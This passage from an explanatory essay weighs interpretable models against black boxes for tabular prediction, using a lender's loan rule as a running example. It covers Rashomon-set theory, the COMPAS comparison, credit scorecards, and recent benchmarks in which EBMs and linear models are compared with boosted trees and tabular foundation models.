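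Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared GOSDT, which searches for the best sparse decision tree, with an ordinary top-down algorithm on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks. GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train. Its trees were much smaller, which made them easier to read, and almost as accurate as the ordinary trees.

This computation is a small expense for a lender. Billa and colleagues gave each method one processor core and at most five minutes to train its final model, and a lender might use the resulting tree for years. Staff time probably costs more. Rudin and colleagues warn that developers of interpretable models invariably discover problems in the data, which delays deployment, and that they may need several rounds of discussion with experts to decide what "interpretable" should mean for the task.

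### Why a simple accurate model often exists

The approximation error would also be small if the interpretable class always contained a model nearly as good as the best black box. Rudin and her colleagues argue that it often does because the data are noisy, meaning that the recorded facts don't fully determine the outcome.

The loan rule shows how a simpler model can be almost as accurate when the data are noisy. Suppose the lender's 1,000 past loans include 125 from each of the eight kinds of borrower. If all 125 borrowers with heavy debts, a new job and no missed payments failed to repay, the lender needs all three questions, because a simpler rule that refuses only people who have missed a payment would make 125 more mistakes. But suppose that 65 of them failed to repay and 60 repaid. Refusing this group then means 60 mistakes and accepting it means 65, so the simpler rule makes only five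 more mistakes in 1,000 loans.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this kind of observation into a theory. For a class F with training loss L and a chosen margin θ, they define the Rashomon set of nearly best models as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + θ }

The Rashomon set is named after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set. For example, a lender who approves or rejects each of eight kinds of borrower has 256 possible rules. If the outcomes for three kinds are split 65 to 60, the lender can decide those three either way and make at most 15 extra mistakes. If the margin is 20 mistakes, and deciding any other kind the wrong way would exceed it, the Rashomon set contains eight of the 256 rules, a ratio of about 3%.

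When the ratio is large, a simple class is more likely to include one of the good models. Semenova and her coauthors show this by assuming that the simple class is a random sample from a complex class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the complex class is close to the best, a simple class of 526 models has a 99% guarantee that its lowest training error will be close to the lowest error possible in the complex class. The guarantee allows for some sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. If only 0.1% is close to the best, the simple class needs 5,156 models.

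The researchers acknowledge that real points tables are not a random sample of all possible models, so they proved another theorem with two conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it, and the loss must be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar losses. If both conditions hold and the Rashomon set is large enough to contain several separate balls of similar models, it contains at least one simple model for each ball.

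*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why the set is often large. In Rudin's summary, noise makes models do worse on new cases than on the training examples, so an analyst who sees poor test results switches to a simpler class to avoid overfitting. A larger share of the models in that class perform nearly as well as its best model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that an even simpler class is then likely to contain models that are about as accurate.

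### When the argument fails

The argument fails if all the simple models behave very differently from the accurate ones. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two facts is true of them and repay otherwise. No points table that scores the two facts separately can get all four combinations right. A larger Rashomon set of neural networks would not help unless it included models that behave quite differently.

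It can also fail if a tiny change in a model causes a jump in the loss. This can happen when the loss counts wrong decisions, because a score that moves from 1.99 to 2 can turn a correct acceptance into a wrong refusal. Many algorithms avoid this by training with smoother losses, but the lender cares about how many decisions are wrong.

Problems with little noise are the most important exception. A photograph either contains a chair or doesn't, so a good enough model could be right every time, and a slightly simpler one may be clearly worse. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in such cases, and that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language for this reason. In these fields, she and her colleagues defend interpretable neural networks rather than small trees. The previous section described what language models lose under such constraints.

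Even where the theory applies, nobody can confirm some of its assumptions, because they concern a model's error on all future cases. As an indirect check, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest first running several standard algorithms, which is quick, and seeing whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and it's worth spending time on the harder search for an interpretable model.

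"Simple" in the theorems also differs from "interpretable" in Miller's sense. The theorems measure the complexity of a class of functions, not how well people can understand them. For example, one result that the researchers quote implies that a model with only five possible outputs can approximate any risk score between 0 and 1 to within 0.1. But the boundaries between the five levels could be so intricate that no applicant could work out which level she was in.

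### COMPAS and the credit scorecard

The best-known example of an unnecessary black box is COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether people will commit further crimes. US courts use it in decisions about bail, parole and sentencing. It can require more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected results. According to Rudin and colleagues, COMPAS seems no more accurate than a very sparse decision tree that uses only a couple of variables.

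Rudin and Carlson describe a tree of this kind that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person has more than three prior crimes. If the person has three or fewer and is at least 26, it predicts no arrest. If the person has three or fewer and is under 26, the prediction also depends on the exact number of prior crimes and whether any were committed as a juvenile. Anyone who disagreed with a prediction could check every fact behind it in a minute.

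This comparison is good evidence against COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Since the formula is secret, outsiders can't tell whether its designers made good use of the 130 variables, and another complicated model might do better. Future arrests are also very hard to predict, and according to the Rashomon argument, complicated models should have little advantage on such problems.

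When Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and interpretability conflict, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied that he had seen no such dilemma. On one of his datasets, every model he fitted with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm and says that newer experiments with the company's data have again found no trade-off.

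However, a scorecard with 27 characteristics is much longer than the lender's three questions, and few applicants could work through it. Hoadley's result shows that an additive model can match a neural network of that period, but it doesn't show that a model short enough to fit on an index card can.

### Benchmarks on tables

Newer benchmarks compare many methods on the same datasets. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks with tables. They rank methods by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a method with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91% of comparisons. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points.

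The most readable serious competitor is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It is a generalized additive model. The table gives results from the leaderboard that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published at the end of October 2026. It had 99 entries. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was than the entry's, averaged over the datasets:

| Method | Type | Elo | Comparisons won | Room for improvement |
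|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 94.6% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 61.6% | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 60.5% | 16.7% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 44.9% | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | Average of many trees | 1,000 | 20.2% | 28.0% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 19.3% | 33.8% |

These are the results after tuning each method and averaging several versions of it, except for the foundation model and the random forest. A single tuned EBM, which is what a person would read, does slightly worse, with 1,220 points.

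Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, not on the size of its wins. The EBM's rating implies that it should beat LightGBM on only 28.9% of datasets, but the last column suggests that the difference in error is small. If the best method's error on a dataset is 100, the averages in that column correspond to roughly 105 for Kumo-Tabular, 121 for LightGBM, 126 for the EBM and 151 for the linear model. Choosing an EBM over LightGBM therefore adds about 4% to the error, which would raise an error of 0.100 to about 0.104.

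A foundation model for tables is a large neural network trained on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones. It takes the lender's past loans and the new application as input and predicts the outcome without further training. Even boosted trees are now far behind the best of these models. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in TabArena's top ten was either a foundation model or a highly optimized system that combines methods automatically. An EBM has about 20% more error than Kumo-Tabular.

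Foundation models are also harder to interpret than the black boxes they outperform. The lender would have no rule fitted to its own loans that it could inspect, not even a complicated one, because each decision depends on both the network and all the past loans.

These results make part of Rudin's case out of date. In 2021, she and her colleagues wrote that neural networks generally had no advantage on tabular data, and in 2025 she wrote that complex networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems". Neural networks now have a clear advantage on average across TabArena's datasets. But the overall ranking doesn't separate noisy datasets from clean ones. Large gains on a few clean datasets could account for much of the average difference, and the best interpretable models might still match foundation models on problems as noisy as predicting arrests or loan defaults. Results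 for each dataset, sorted by how predictable the outcome is, would test the Rashomon argument better.

Linear models seem to lose less on yes-or-no tasks. Cheng and colleagues report that the linear model scored 949 on the 98 classification datasets in BeyondArena, a larger benchmark. XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, scored 1,000 with its default settings, so the linear model should win about 43% of comparisons with it. Kumo-Tabular scored 1,405.

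### Differences between interpretable models

The choice of interpretable model can matter as much as the choice between an interpretable model and a black box. Billa and colleagues compared nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets where the target was a number, such as a price, and seven methods on 79 yes-or-no tasks. EBMs did best overall at predicting numbers, but their lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, was not statistically significant. Linear models ranked near the bottom on the same datasets.

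On the yes-or-no tasks, EBMs had a small lead and most of the other methods overlapped in performance. The researchers could not predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how cleanly the two classes separated. A lender deciding whether to accept applicants could therefore try several readable models and might lose little accuracy by choosing the one applicants find clearest. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy the lender would lose by using a readable model instead.

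Smaller comparisons with black boxes have mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes research by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks in drug development. Averages of many models were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, but the difference was limited. The same review reports that a study of real policy problems found no direct trade-off, and also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable.

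### Where a gap remains

On tabular data, the clearest gap in accuracy is now between additive models and foundation models. There may be a larger gap between additive models and models ordinary applicants could follow. TabArena's 99 entries don't include a single small decision tree or a table of whole-number points, and its linear models are no substitute because they can have hundreds of features. Billa and colleagues did include small trees, but they measured readability by counting nodes and didn't ask anyone to read the trees.

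The average gap also matters less to a lender than the gap on its own loans. Foundation models make this gap easy to measure because they need no further training. The lender could run one on its past loans and compare its error with that of the best points table it can build. If the foundation model misjudges 110 of 1,000 test applicants and the table misjudges 115, the lender would have to decide whether being able to tell all 1,000 people exactly why it accepted or refused them justifies five more wrong decisions. If the table misjudges 160, the lender should probably first look for a question to add, since a fourth or fifth question may recover most of the difference and still fit on the card.
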